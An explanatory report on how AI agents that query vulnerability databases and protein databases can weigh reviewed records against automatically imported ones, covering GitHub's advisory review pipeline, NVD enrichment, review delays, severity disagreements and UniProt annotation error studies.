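# Trust tiers for reviewed and automatically imported records in databases used by AI agents

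## Databases that mix reviewed and imported records

Many databases mix records that people have checked against stated criteria with records that software copied from elsewhere and published without review. An operator can separate the two by sorting records into *trust tiers*, classes of records that a system treats alike because they have a similar history and similar review. This sorting matters more now that AI agents read these databases. An *agent* here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as database queries, and acting on the results. It may act on a record before any person has seen it.

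The GitHub Advisory Database is a public example of a database that mixes reviewed and imported records. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, uses it to list known security flaws in open-source packages and calls each record an advisory. Some advisories are *curated entries*, which a person has checked against stated criteria, before or after publication. GitHub checks that the report is valid and the description full, and maps the flaw to a package in a programming ecosystem it supports. Most advisories are *auto-ingested entries*, which software copied or generated and then published without a person checking them. GitHub takes these directly from the feed of the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue of software flaws, and labels them "unreviewed". In *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026),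 Segal, Segal and colleagues found that GitHub had reviewed 23,563 of 288,604 advisories by August 2025.

### How an agent looks something up

A language model produces text, which another program must turn into a database query. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to outside software, defines the steps. The program that runs the model (the client) first fetches a list of tools from a server, each with a name, a description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The model reads the descriptions together with the user's request, picks a tool and writes the inputs. The client sends these to the server as a call, the server runs the query, and the client adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then gives an answer, makes another call or changes some code.

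Coding agents already query the Advisory Database. In May, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of a tool that lets developers ask an agent to check a branch for vulnerable dependencies, the outside packages that a project uses. The agent sends the list of dependencies to the database and gets back the affected packages, the severity of each flaw and the versions that fix it. GitHub also runs this check automatically when an agent adds a dependency. According to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026), the automatic check covers Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's own Copilot.

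The model receives records as text. The protocol lets a server return structured data but recommends that it also send the same data as a text block. It defines optional annotations for a result's intended audience, priority and last modification time, but no standard annotation for where a record came from or whether anyone reviewed it. A database can put that information in the record itself, as GitHub does. The sample record in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for global security advisories* has about two dozen fields, mostly identifiers, links, dates and scores, including a field named "type" with the value "reviewed".

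A person browsing GitHub's website can identify unreviewed advisories more easily than an agent reading a tool result, because the site lists them in a separate section and has a button to filter them out. The tool result doesn't preserve that layout. Reviewed and imported advisories both arrive with an identifier, a severity rating and a paragraph of similar technical prose, because importers are designed to convert outside records into the database's own format. If the tool returns only affected packages, severity and fixed versions, it also drops the one word that marks an advisory's review status. Whether that word affects a model's output when it is included would have to be tested.

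### Two advisories that disagree

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent whether a project can safely stay on version 2.4.1 of *quillparse*, an invented package that reads uploaded documents. The agent's tool searches reviewed and unreviewed advisories together and returns two records. These are also invented, but they contain the kinds of information found in GitHub's advisories.

| | Reviewed advisory | Imported advisory |
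|---|---|---|
| Content | Before version 2.4.0, an attacker can read files outside the upload folder. Version 2.4.0 fixes this. | The fix in 2.4.0 is incomplete. The attack still works in every version through 2.4.1. |
| Origin | The package's maintainer | An outside researcher, by way of the NVD feed |
| Published | March 10, 2025 | November 24, 2026 |
| GitHub's review | March 11, 2025 | None |
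| Supporting material | Link to the code change that made the fix | Link to a short script that is meant to reproduce the attack |
| Severity | High | Critical |

The maintainer released version 2.4.1 in September 2025. The project is safe if the reviewed advisory is complete, but if the imported advisory is correct, anyone who can upload a document can read the server's files. The two records don't contain enough information to determine which is the case.

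The agent's next step depends on its *reliance* on each record, meaning how much the record changes its answer, its confidence, its further searching or its actions. Reliance comes in degrees. The agent could ignore the imported advisory. It could answer "probably safe" and mention the newer report, or read the source code of 2.4.1 before answering. It could also start rewriting the project's upload code based on the import alone.

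### What the word "trusted" runs together

A single label of "trusted" or "untrusted" combines a record's origin, its review, the strength of its evidence and its age. In the quillparse case, these factors do not all favor the same advisory. Marking the reviewed advisory "trusted" and the imported one "untrusted", then telling the agent to follow the trusted record, would hide those differences.

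A record's origin is part of its *provenance*, the history of who or what produced it, from which source, by which steps and when. The maintainer knows quillparse better than anyone, which is a reason to trust the reviewed advisory. But the maintainer also wrote the fix, and people are not the best judges of whether their own fixes are complete. The imported advisory comes from a researcher with no stake in the fix, but it passed through more intermediaries, and the agent may know nothing about the researcher.

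*Review status* covers whether anyone has checked a record, who did so, against what criteria and when. GitHub's published criteria are validity, a full description and correct package information. They do not include testing whether the patch fixes the flaw, so reviewed status is better evidence that a flaw existed before 2.4.0 than that 2.4.0 removed it. The label "unreviewed" is even less clear. Jonathan Evans, a curator of the database, called it "a bit of a misnomer" in an article for GitHub, because analysts have looked at many of these advisories. An advisory can remain unreviewed because it is waiting its turn, the affected package is outside the supported ecosystems, or it does not describe a valid vulnerability. An agent that sees only the label cannot tell a report that nobody has opened from one that an analyst has read and judged invalid.

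An unreviewed record can contain better evidence than a reviewed one. The link in the reviewed advisory shows that the maintainer changed some code, but not that the change was enough. The script in the imported advisory may be worthless, but if it runs against 2.4.1 and reads a file it should not be able to read, then 2.4.1 is vulnerable, regardless of who wrote the script or whether GitHub ever reviews the record.

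A record's age also affects how much to trust it. GitHub's format has separate dates for publication, last update, GitHub's review, publication in the NVD and withdrawal. For quillparse, the review date matters most. The reviewer finished in March 2025, six months before version 2.4.1 existed. No reviewer has checked 2.4.1, and the advisory only implies that it is unaffected. This is an example of *staleness*, which means that a record's subject or source has changed since anyone last checked the record. A stale record may still be correct, and a new one is not necessarily more reliable. The imported advisory is new, so other people have had little time to refute it.

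Each property can change without the others. If GitHub reviews the imported advisory tomorrow, its review status changes but its origin and evidence do not. If the maintainer releases version 2.4.2, both records become out of date but are otherwise unchanged. If another researcher runs the script and reports that it fails, only the evidence changes. Operators probably still have to sort records into a few trust tiers, since a separate rule for every combination of properties would be hard to write and harder to maintain. But they have to base a record's tier on the separate properties and on the question being asked. The reviewed advisory is a good basis for telling a developer to stop using version 2.3, but its review counts for much less when the question is about version 2.4.1.

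### Why operators keep records that nobody has checked

Until December 2021, GitHub's advisory database contained only advisories that the company's Security Lab had curated and approved. GitHub dropped this policy because users sometimes could not find the advisory they were searching for. It began automatically publishing new entries from the NVD feed in a separate section for unreviewed advisories. A search for "WordPress plugin", GitHub's own example, now returned both reviewed and unreviewed advisories, and users could filter the results to show only reviewed ones. Dependabot, GitHub's service that alerts developers to vulnerable dependencies, would continue to base those alerts on reviewed advisories only.

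That covered only new entries. In June 2022 GitHub imported the NVD's entire back catalogue so that a search would find advisories of any age, and it put the new total at over 160,000. Evans later said that GitHub keeps these advisories, most of which will never be reviewed, because users should not have to search several databases.

The feed also provides raw material for curated entries. According to Evans's figures, the NVD is by far the noisiest of GitHub's sources, but it was the only source for 7,450 advisories, about 80% of all those that rest on a single source. This is a reason for GitHub to read the feed, but not to show the unreviewed part to the public, because GitHub could import everything, review it in private and publish the results.

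The argument for showing imported records before they are reviewed is speed. In *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), Segal, Segal and colleagues measured how long advisories waited between publication at their source and GitHub's review. The average was 35 days for advisories published from July 2022 through August 2025, and about 19 days for a more recent comparison group. These averages cover only reviewed advisories. During the wait, an imported record may be the only public notice the database can offer, while attackers can already read about the vulnerability in the NVD.

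GitHub has gone further with malicious packages. *Case Study* (2026), published by the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, describes how GitHub widened its malware advisories from npm, the JavaScript package registry, to eight ecosystems. The manager of the Dependabot team said that extending GitHub's own detection that far would have taken years. GitHub instead imported a community database of more than 238,000 reports, which security firms and researchers fill through automated feeds and submissions. GitHub's importer validates the reports, handles withdrawals, limits batch size and links each record to the upstream change that produced it, so that staff can undo a bad batch. Developers who have switched on malware alerts can receive one as soon as an advisory appears.

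GitHub sends alerts for imported malware reports but not for imported vulnerability reports, probably because delaying a malware alert is more dangerous. A malicious package can steal a developer's credentials on installation, and the attacker can use them to compromise more packages, while an ordinary flaw does harm only once somebody exploits it.

### Relying on a wrong import, ignoring a correct one

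If the imported quillparse advisory is false and the agent relies on it, the agent will replace a sound package or rewrite working code to remove a flaw that does not exist. The Next Web's *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* reported in August 2026 on an investigation by the security firm JFrog into a new GitHub account that had posted 55 vulnerability reports within days. JFrog found that 54 were fabricated. Several blamed functions in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that did not exist in the versions cited. Fakes still reached the NVD, which marked them critical. Anyone can submit a report through a public form, and the bodies that assign the identifiers largely trust the submitter. The article does not establish that any of the fakes entered GitHub's database, but a program that copies the NVD feed without checking validity cannot keep them out.

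The Next Web warns that an agent given such a record may search for a function that does not exist and then change working code. This is a prediction rather than a recorded incident, but agents can now make such changes. Developers can assign Dependabot alerts to coding agents, which write patches or downgrade packages. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026) cautions that these fixes can be incomplete or introduce new problems. Because those vulnerability alerts come from reviewed advisories, agents that work from them are better protected than agents that search the whole database.

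Suppose the imported advisory is correct and the agent ignores it. The agent reports that 2.4.1 is safe, the developer moves on, and the vulnerability stays unpatched. This error is harder to catch than a needless patch, because there is no code change for a colleague to question. It is also easy to make, because GitHub's query interface returns only reviewed advisories unless the caller asks for another type. The corresponding agent tool does the same, according to the copy of GitHub's code hosted by Glama, a directory of such tools. An agent that keeps the default would receive the reviewed quillparse advisory and no sign that a second record exists. For a package outside the supported ecosystems, it would receive an empty list, which a careless agent will report as "no known vulnerabilities".

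No blanket rule for imported records avoids both false alarms and missed flaws. An agent that discards every import will never patch an imaginary flaw because of one, but it will miss every real flaw that GitHub has not reviewed. Even the account that JFrog investigated had posted one genuine bug, with false details, among its 54 invented ones. How much an agent should rely on imported records depends on how often they are wrong and how much more accurate the reviewed ones are.

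## What review status tells you in vulnerability databases

Whether GitHub has reviewed an advisory in its database depends heavily on which software the advisory concerns and how the report reached GitHub, so review status is weaker evidence of accuracy than an agent might assume.

### From a report to an advisory

Most public vulnerability records begin as a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, which has an identifier, a description and links. Organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers and write the records. *Never Emitted* (Syed, 2026) reports that there were 543 CNAs in August 2026. Many are software makers that cover their own products, and GitHub covers the projects it hosts. MITRE, the US nonprofit that helps run the CVE program, assigns identifiers to reports that arrive through a public form.

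NIST, the US standards agency, runs the NVD, which copies each published CVE record. NIST's analysts may then add *enrichment*, meaning details such as a severity score, a category of weakness and a machine-readable list of affected products. GitHub copies the NVD's feed, and its curators review the entries about packages in 12 supported ecosystems, including npm for JavaScript, pip for Python and Maven for Java.

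Maintainers can take a shorter route by drafting an advisory in the project's own GitHub repository, working on the fix in private and then publishing both. GitHub reviews this *repository advisory* and adds it to the database. In the data Segal and colleagues collected, 6,220 of the 23,563 reviewed advisories began this way, while all 265,041 unreviewed ones came from the NVD.

Records can lose information as they pass from one database to the next. Syed traced 43 CVE records that named the person who found or reported the flaw. None of the NVD's copies kept the name, because the NVD's format has no field for it. GitHub shows such credits on its website but left them out of all 238 of the CVE records in Syed's sample that it had written. An agent may therefore have to find the original report to learn who reported the second quillparse flaw.

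Some flaws never enter the NVD, so databases that import from it have nothing to copy. Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software*, found that 99.3% of GitHub's security advisories refer to the NVD. They also describe a flaw that the NVD had no record of, because someone had reserved its CVE identifier but never filled in the entry.

Fabricated reports can pass through the same pipeline because no step requires anyone to reproduce the flaw. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how JFrog built the SQLite versions named in the invented reports and ran the supplied attack code under a tool that detects memory errors, and nothing crashed. One report placed the flaw at lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has only 2,706 lines in that version. Red Hat, which distributes Linux, had given another report the maximum severity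 score of 10, then lowered it to 7.6 a day later. A severity score rates how bad a flaw would be if the description were true, so a high score does not confirm the description.

Hipp (2026) writes in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that SQLite's lead developer could have exposed the fakes quickly, but that MITRE never contacted the project. Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list, in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, that MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its analysis. An agent can check whether a CVE record's current status is "rejected", which an older copy may not show.

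Reviewed advisories contain mistakes too. Six of the 309 that Syed collected cited CVE identifiers for which the official CVE service returned no record. Another advisory was available through GitHub's query interface but missing from the bulk files that other databases copy.

### How long review takes

Segal and colleagues measured two delays, both ending when GitHub reviews an advisory. The first starts when the advisory is published or, for imports, when it appears in GitHub's database. The second starts when the first fixed version is released. These are their figures for advisories published after June 2022, when GitHub had finished importing the NVD's back catalogue.

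| Source | Publication to review, median | Publication to review, 95th percentile | Patch to review, median | Patch to review, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository advisory | 0.45 days | 4.5 days | 2 days | 130 days |
| NVD | 0.84 days | 146 days | 28 days | 1,152 days |

GitHub reviewed 95% of the repository advisories and 78% of the NVD advisories within five days, but some of the NVD advisories waited for months. Older records waited longer, so the median wait for all NVD advisories since 2019 was 35 days and the 95th percentile was 834 days.

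The delay between a patch and the advisory's review matters more to a developer, because attackers can study a patch to learn what it fixes. For half of the NVD advisories, the review came more than 28 days after the patch. Until then, an agent that searched only reviewed advisories would have missed the flaw.

Wrong dates can distort such measurements. In November, MITRE acknowledged that 87% of its recent CVE records have inaccurate publication times (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). Segal and colleagues used GitHub's own publication dates for imported records, so the errors should have little effect on their publication-to-review figures. An agent that calculates a record's age from MITRE's dates could get it wrong.

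These delays cover only advisories that GitHub eventually reviewed. The other 92% have no review date because GitHub never reviewed them, so the calculation leaves them out. The median of 0.84 days therefore describes reviewed advisories, not a typical import.

GitHub had reviewed, by its own count, 18,295 of 267,429 NVD advisories, or 6.8%. If it eventually reviews the same share of new imports, and 78% of those reviews happen within five days, then an import still unreviewed after five days has roughly a 1.6% chance of ever being reviewed. The chance is much higher for packages in supported ecosystems, so an agent should check the ecosystem before drawing any conclusion from the wait.

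### A queueing model of the delay

To explain the gap between the two routes, Segal and colleagues built a model of advisories waiting in line. An advisory enters the model when its patch comes out, and λ advisories enter per day on average. A fraction p of them go to the NVD first and spend an average of 1/μ2 days there. They do not hold each other up at this stage. All advisories then join a single queue, where GitHub can review an average of μ1 per day in order of arrival. The average time from patch to review is

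T = 1/(μ1 − λ) + p/μ2

The paper's values are λ = 3.413, μ1 = 3.433, μ2 = 0.006 and p = 0.474. The wait in GitHub's queue is 1/(3.433 − 3.413), or 50 days. The NVD stage adds 0.474/0.006, or 79 days, averaged over all advisories, for a total of 129 days. If only 10% of advisories went through the NVD first, that stage would add 16.7 days and the total would fall to 66.7 days.

The formula is very sensitive to the difference between μ1 and λ. With these values, GitHub can review only 0.6% more advisories than arrive. One extra advisory every 100 days would double the wait in the queue to 100 days, and if λ rose above 3.433 the queue would grow without limit.

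Segal and colleagues chose μ1 so that the model would reproduce the average delay they had observed, so its value is not a measurement of GitHub's capacity. The model also fits averages better than typical cases. In a queue of this kind, an average wait of 50 days implies a median of about 35, but the observed median for repository advisories, the closest comparison group, was 2 days. A small number of very late reviews probably accounts for much of the average.

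The projected fall to 66.7 days assumes that advisories moved to the faster route would be reviewed as quickly as those already on it. That may be optimistic, because projects that use repository advisories tend to be better maintained. About 69% of them have a written security policy, compared with 40% of other projects.

A quick review is not necessarily thorough. Segal and colleagues counted how many advisory reviews each credited reviewer had already completed. The median was 0 for repository advisories and 33 for the rest, which they take as a sign that maintainers mostly handle their own advisories. The review of the quillparse advisory took one day, which is normal for a maintainer's report and is not evidence of the advisory's quality.

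### Why "unreviewed" does not mean "probably false"

An advisory can stay unreviewed because GitHub does not consider it a valid vulnerability, but the other possible reasons do not count against it. GitHub's published totals do not break unreviewed advisories down by reason.

Most unreviewed advisories are probably for software outside the ecosystems GitHub supports. GitHub has reviewed 6.8% of the advisories from the NVD, which covers all kinds of software, but 90% of those from specialist databases for Python and Rust, which it supports. Microsoft, the Linux kernel project and WPScan, which tracks flaws in WordPress, wrote about a quarter of the 4,889 CVE records Syed counted from the summer of 2026. Developers get little of the software in those records from the package registries that GitHub covers.

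In the data from Segal and colleagues, 47% of unreviewed advisories are rated high or critical in severity, compared with 49% of reviewed ones. An agent that ignored unreviewed advisories would discard about 125,000 with those ratings.

Developers mostly get SQLite, a C library, from outside the supported registries, so GitHub would normally leave a report of a genuine SQLite flaw unreviewed, just like a fabricated one. An agent can't use the "unreviewed" label to tell them apart. It has to look at SQLite's own security page or check whether the supposedly vulnerable code exists.

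For a package in a supported ecosystem, how much the label tells an agent depends on the advisory's age. GitHub reviews about 90% of the NVD advisories it eventually reviews within two weeks, so an agent should treat the imported quillparse advisory as awaiting review during that time. If it is still unreviewed after several months, an analyst may have looked at it and rejected it, but it could also be one of the few that wait that long. The agent should then look for more evidence before acting, since the delay alone doesn't justify dismissing the advisory.

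### NIST no longer enriches every record

The NVD now also has a large group of records that no analyst has worked on. NIST used to aim to enrich every CVE, but NIST (2026) announced that from April 15 it would give priority to certain groups. According to VPN Central's *NIST shifts NVD to a risk-based model as CVE volume keeps climbing*, these are flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to be exploited, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as defined by a US executive order. NIST aims to enrich the known exploited flaws within one business day.

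All other CVEs still appear in the NVD, but NIST marks them as lowest priority and does not schedule them for immediate enrichment. It also moved its backlog of unenriched CVEs from before March 1, 2026 into the category "Not Scheduled". Users can email NIST to ask for a particular record to be enriched, and NIST will do so as resources allow.

A "Not Scheduled" status reflects NIST's workload, not a finding that the report is unconvincing or the flaw harmless. NIST warns that such flaws may have a significant impact on affected systems. The record still has the submitter's description and score, if one was supplied, but it may lack NIST's list of affected products, so a tool that searches by product can miss it.

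NIST made the change because it could not keep up with CVE submissions. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST enriched almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 CVEs had been recorded that year (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). If NIST only matched its 2025 output, it would enrich about four in ten of them.

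Two US agencies are trying to improve vulnerability data. In August, NIST asked for public input on modernizing the NVD for AI-powered vulnerability research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In September, CISA published a framework for better CVE data (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

An agent needs to see NIST's status and GitHub's status separately, not combined in a single "reviewed" field. GitHub can review an advisory whose CVE record NIST has not enriched, and NIST can fully analyze a flaw in software that GitHub does not cover.

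### Errors in the affected versions

A developer who asks whether version 2.4.1 is safe depends on the list of affected versions. *CLOVERY* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in such lists. A "false safe" error omits a vulnerable version, which leaves systems exposed, while a "false vulnerable" error includes a safe version, which leads to needless updates. If the imported quillparse advisory is right, the reviewed one contains a false safe error.

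*The (Un)Reliability of NVD Vulnerable Versions Data* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) checked flaws in Google's Chrome browser and found that the NVD both listed versions that weren't vulnerable and missed versions that were. Roughly a quarter of the Chrome CVEs had a wrong version, according to the summary in *Cleaning the NVD* (2020). The more recent *Clovery* paper reports wrong versions in 65.65% of its C and C++ test cases. Each study covers a particular kind of software, so these percentages are not an error rate for the whole NVD. C and C++ projects also mostly fall outside GitHub's supported ecosystems, so the results may not apply to a Python or JavaScript package.

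Correctly listing the versions a flaw affects takes a lot of work. For *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a reference set of 1,128 flaws from nine C and C++ projects. Two experienced annotators independently found the vulnerable code for each flaw and traced it back to the change that introduced it. They counted every version between that change and the fix as affected. They disagreed at first on 11.9% of the flaws, and a third annotator settled those cases. The work took about half a person-hour per flaw. At that rate, checking 100,000 new CVEs would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working full time for a year.

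Chen and colleagues then tested 12 automated tools on the same flaws. No tool found the exact set of affected versions for more than 45% of the flaws. This is a reason for caution when importing version lists from older tools. It is poor evidence about current AI agents, though, because the only tool based on a language model used Llama 3.1 70B, which is far behind the models now available.

The closest thing to a comparison between databases covers their links to fixes. *Mapping NVD Records to Their Vulnerability-fixing Commits* (2025) checked samples of links from vulnerability records to the code changes that supposedly fixed the flaws. In GitHub's database, 407 of 440 links (92.5%) were correct, compared with 256 of 296 (86.4%) in OSV, an open database that combines vulnerability records from many sources. The published comparison does not separate reviewed from unreviewed advisories.

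Some scanner evaluations cannot detect errors in the database they use as a reference. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) tests scanners by comparing their results with OSV's data on which versions are affected. This method would give a scanner credit for repeating an OSV error and mark it down for correcting one.

### Disagreements over severity

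Two organizations that assess the same flaw often give it different severity scores. The usual scoring system, CVSS, combines ratings of things like how hard the attack is and whether the victim has to do something into a score from 0 to 10. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the NVD's scores with those of the CNAs that submitted the records. The scores conflicted for 26,931 of the 43,997 CVEs that both had scored, or 61%.

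Zhang and colleagues consulted the NVD, six CNAs and other experts, and identified eight causes of conflicting severity ratings. Some conflicts are legitimate. A Linux distributor that turns on a protective feature by default may be right to rate a flaw lower than the NVD does, and a vendor may know technical details that NIST's analysts cannot see. Other conflicts come from mistakes, vague descriptions or ambiguity in CVSS. Two analysts who had carried out an attack on runC, a tool for running software containers, rated it themselves, and their ratings did not fully match those of the NVD or any of the three Linux distributors in the comparison.

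A single organization can also rate matching records differently. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft records in which every record had the same description, weakness type and affected product. Microsoft gave different ratings within 75 of those groups, and the NVD did so within 62. Some of these flaws may differ in ways the descriptions omit, but an agent that reads only the record cannot tell why the ratings differ.

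After January 2025, the share of CNAs whose median record differed from the NVD's on at least one metric fell from 48% to 16%. This may overstate the improvement in agreement, because the comparison counts a record as agreement when only the CNA has scored it. NIST has since stopped routinely adding its own score when the submitter provides one, so agreement measured this way will appear to rise further even though fewer records will have a second score.

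GitHub's own scores show similar differences. In *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 09/04/2025* (2025), NIST checked 40 CVEs that GitHub had scored and agreed with 249 of the 320 metric ratings (77.8%), an average of almost two disagreements per CVE. Sonatype's *Trust Issues* reports that only 19% of severity categories matched across sources in its analysis of 1,552 open-source CVEs. Sonatype sells security data, so it has an interest in finding fault with public databases, but its result is consistent with the others. An agent should name the organization that gave a score and should not treat the score as settled just because a person reviewed the record.

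### Threat-intelligence feeds

Threat-intelligence feeds list internet addresses, web domains and files that their publishers link to attacks. Security software often imports these feeds automatically. As with unreviewed advisories, a missing entry may mean that something is safe or only that nobody has reported it.

*BotScan* (2026) describes a scanner that found 183 live servers controlling networks of hijacked devices, and reports how three services classified them. VirusTotal flagged 144, URLhaus flagged 132, and IBM X-Force flagged only 30. The study counted the 153 servers that X-Force did not flag as "benign" because they did not meet its criteria for malicious addresses. An agent that relied on that label would have trusted most of these servers. The study recorded most or all of the servers that VirusTotal and URLhaus missed as "unreported", which makes the lack of information much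 clearer to an agent. Since every server in the test was malicious, the results show how often the services miss threats but not how often they raise false alarms.

Feeds also overlap little. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites earlier work by Bouwman and colleagues, who had full access to the paid feeds of two leading vendors and found an overlap of only 2.5% to 4.0% for the threat actors that the vendors tracked. An entry's absence from a second feed is therefore weak evidence that the first feed is wrong.

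Delay explains part of the difference. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects signs of attacks from social media. Over 31 days it gathered 4,914 domains and web addresses, and 95.4% of them were not in PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites. Some may have been threats PhishTank had missed, while others may have been false alarms or outside its scope. Across six public feeds, 1,126 items also appeared in TIBlender's results, and TIBlender had found 18.7% of them first. Automatic collection can therefore give earlier warning, but it did not for most of the shared items.

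### No direct comparison of reviewed and unreviewed advisories

None of these studies measures how much more accurate reviewed advisories are than unreviewed ones. Segal and colleagues measured delays, and the other studies compared databases, organizations or tools. JFrog investigated one suspicious account, so its result is not an estimate for imports in general. Syed's data include 148 rejected records among 5,037 CVE identifiers, but that 2.9% is not an error rate, because it omits false records that nobody has challenged and may include records that MITRE and other CNAs rejected for other reasons, such as duplication.

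A direct test would compare random samples of reviewed and unreviewed advisories for packages in the same ecosystems, with similar ages and severity ratings. Experts who could not see the review status would check whether each flaw was real and which versions it affected. Without this matching, the test would partly compare JavaScript packages with Windows and the Linux kernel. Detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 15% would require roughly 700 advisories from each group. At the half hour per flaw that Chen and colleagues needed, checking both groups would take about 700 hours, and probably more, since their annotators already knew the fix for each flaw. Until someone runs such a test, any specific reliability figure that an operator gives an agent for "reviewed" or "unreviewed" advisories is a guess.

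## What review status tells you in protein databases and knowledge graphs

Biologists have checked protein records from a reviewed database and from software-annotated databases against the same standard, a direct comparison that is missing for vulnerability advisories. The reviewed records were far more accurate on average, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the kind of protein.

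### UniProt's two sections

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order is its sequence. Laboratories can read sequences much faster than they can find out what proteins do, so most statements about a protein's function (its *annotation*) are predictions.

UniProt, a free protein database run by European and American institutes, has two sections. Swiss-Prot contains curated entries, each evaluated by an expert using published experiments and computer predictions. TrEMBL contains auto-ingested entries, whose annotations come from software or from whoever submitted the genome, and no curator checks them individually.

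In January, UniProt (2026) counted 202,556,314 unreviewed entries in TrEMBL and 574,627 reviewed entries in Swiss-Prot, a ratio of about 350 to 1. The ratio in GitHub's advisory database is about 11 to 1. By November, Swiss-Prot had grown by only 1,446 entries, to 576,073. At that rate, curators will never review most of TrEMBL.

TrEMBL has probably shrunk since January. In *Capturing the Diversity of Life* (2025), UniProt announced that the database would keep mainly proteins from reference proteomes, the protein sets that best represent each species. This would cut the number of proteins by 43%. EMBL-EBI, one of the institutes behind UniProt, expected the change to be complete after the first half of 2026. The removed sequences remain available in a separate archive, UniParc, so a sequence's absence from the main database doesn't suggest that its old annotation was wrong.

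### Comparing the tiers on 37 enzyme families

*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) compared Swiss-Prot with three databases that relied mostly on automatic annotation: the GenBank NR archive of submitted sequences, the protein records in KEGG (a database of metabolic pathways), and TrEMBL. The comparison used copies of all four downloaded in February 2006.

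The study covered enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, because an enzyme's function is usually specific enough that a record of it is clearly right or wrong. Schnoes and colleagues chose 37 enzyme families that earlier experiments had characterized well. Members of a family carry out the same reaction in the same way. The 37 families belong to six superfamilies. Families in the same superfamily are related and share some of their chemistry but carry out different reactions.

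The researchers collected 7,255 sequences that the databases had labeled with one of the 37 functions. They ran four checks on each sequence and counted its label as wrong if the sequence failed any of them.

1. The sequence had to match the superfamily. The researchers tested this with a hidden Markov model, a statistical profile of the amino acids found at each position in known members.
2. It had to match the profile of the specific family named in the label.
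3. It had to contain the amino acids that the reaction needs, or substitutes that might still work.
4. Its match to the family profile had to reach a cutoff, which the researchers set at the score of the weakest-matching true member.

This method predicts function from sequence, so it can make mistakes too. The researchers checked its classifications of 27 proteins that laboratories had characterized after the initial analysis, and 26 were correct. Loosening the cutoff in the fourth check lowered the error rates somewhat but left most verdicts unchanged.

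In Swiss-Prot, the error rate was close to 0% for most families. In the other three databases, it averaged between 5% and 63%, depending on the superfamily. In 10 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the labels were wrong in at least one database.

| Superfamily | GenBank NR | TrEMBL | KEGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terpene cyclase | 5% | 8% | 3% |
| Enolase | 24% | 22% | 22% |
| Crotonase | 12% | 32% | 46% |

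For terpene cyclases, Swiss-Prot's error rate was 4%, so review made little difference there. Rates also varied widely within a superfamily. In GenBank NR, none of the labels for one family in the enolase superfamily were wrong, but 90% were wrong for another, mandelate racemase. Schnoes and colleagues found that neither a family's size nor the diversity of its sequences explained the variation. An agent therefore can't apply one error rate to all of TrEMBL, and it has no simple way to guess which families are worst.

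Part of the difference between the tiers comes from which proteins they contain rather than from review. Swiss-Prot contains disproportionately many well-studied proteins, which are easier to annotate correctly. Comparing the same protein families in each database reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the individual proteins still differ.

The error rates for the automatic databases may also be higher than for proteins in general, because the study used superfamilies whose members look alike but do different things, which makes them hard for software to label. The study also counted labels with the wrong function as errors even when they included words such as "putative" or "probable". An agent that keeps those words in its answer would mislead its user less than these error rates suggest.

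Swiss-Prot also contained errors, and its error rates were high for a few protein families. One entry listed a soybean protein as the enzyme glyoxalase I. Researchers had shown in 2000 that it was a different enzyme and that another soybean gene produced the real glyoxalase I, but Swiss-Prot still had the wrong label six years later.

### How wrong labels spread

Software often annotates a new protein by finding the most similar protein in a database and copying its label. The new entry can then be the source for the next one. If the first label was wrong, every label copied from it, directly or through other entries, will be wrong too, even if the software finds the closest match each time.

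In GenBank NR, 85% of the errors were *overpredictions*, labels more specific than the evidence supported. Copying labels within a superfamily easily produces this kind of error, because the closest labeled protein may share part of its chemistry with the new one but carry out a different reaction. The similarity is good evidence that the new protein belongs to the superfamily, but the software also copies the name of the exact reaction.

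One sequence in GenBank NR was labeled "mandelate racemase" but did not match that family's profile. It matched fuconate dehydratase, another family in the enolase superfamily, and had all the amino acids needed for that family's reaction. Schnoes and colleagues found 11 very similar sequences with the same apparently wrong label, which suggests that one mistake led to the others.

Copying can also drop a qualification. Pfam, a database of protein building blocks called domains, has a group named "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme", which includes proteins with many functions. Other databases had copied the name without the word "domain", so it looked like the name of an enzyme that carries out both reactions, though no such enzyme exists in that superfamily. The study left these labels out of its error count.

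Wrong labels became more common over time, rising from almost none of the studied sequences submitted to GenBank NR in 1993 to about 40% of those submitted in 2005. When the researchers mapped similar sequences by year, they saw clusters of wrong labels grow around a single early mistake. This pattern is consistent with labels being copied from one record to another, but does not prove it, because GenBank NR does not record how each annotation was made.

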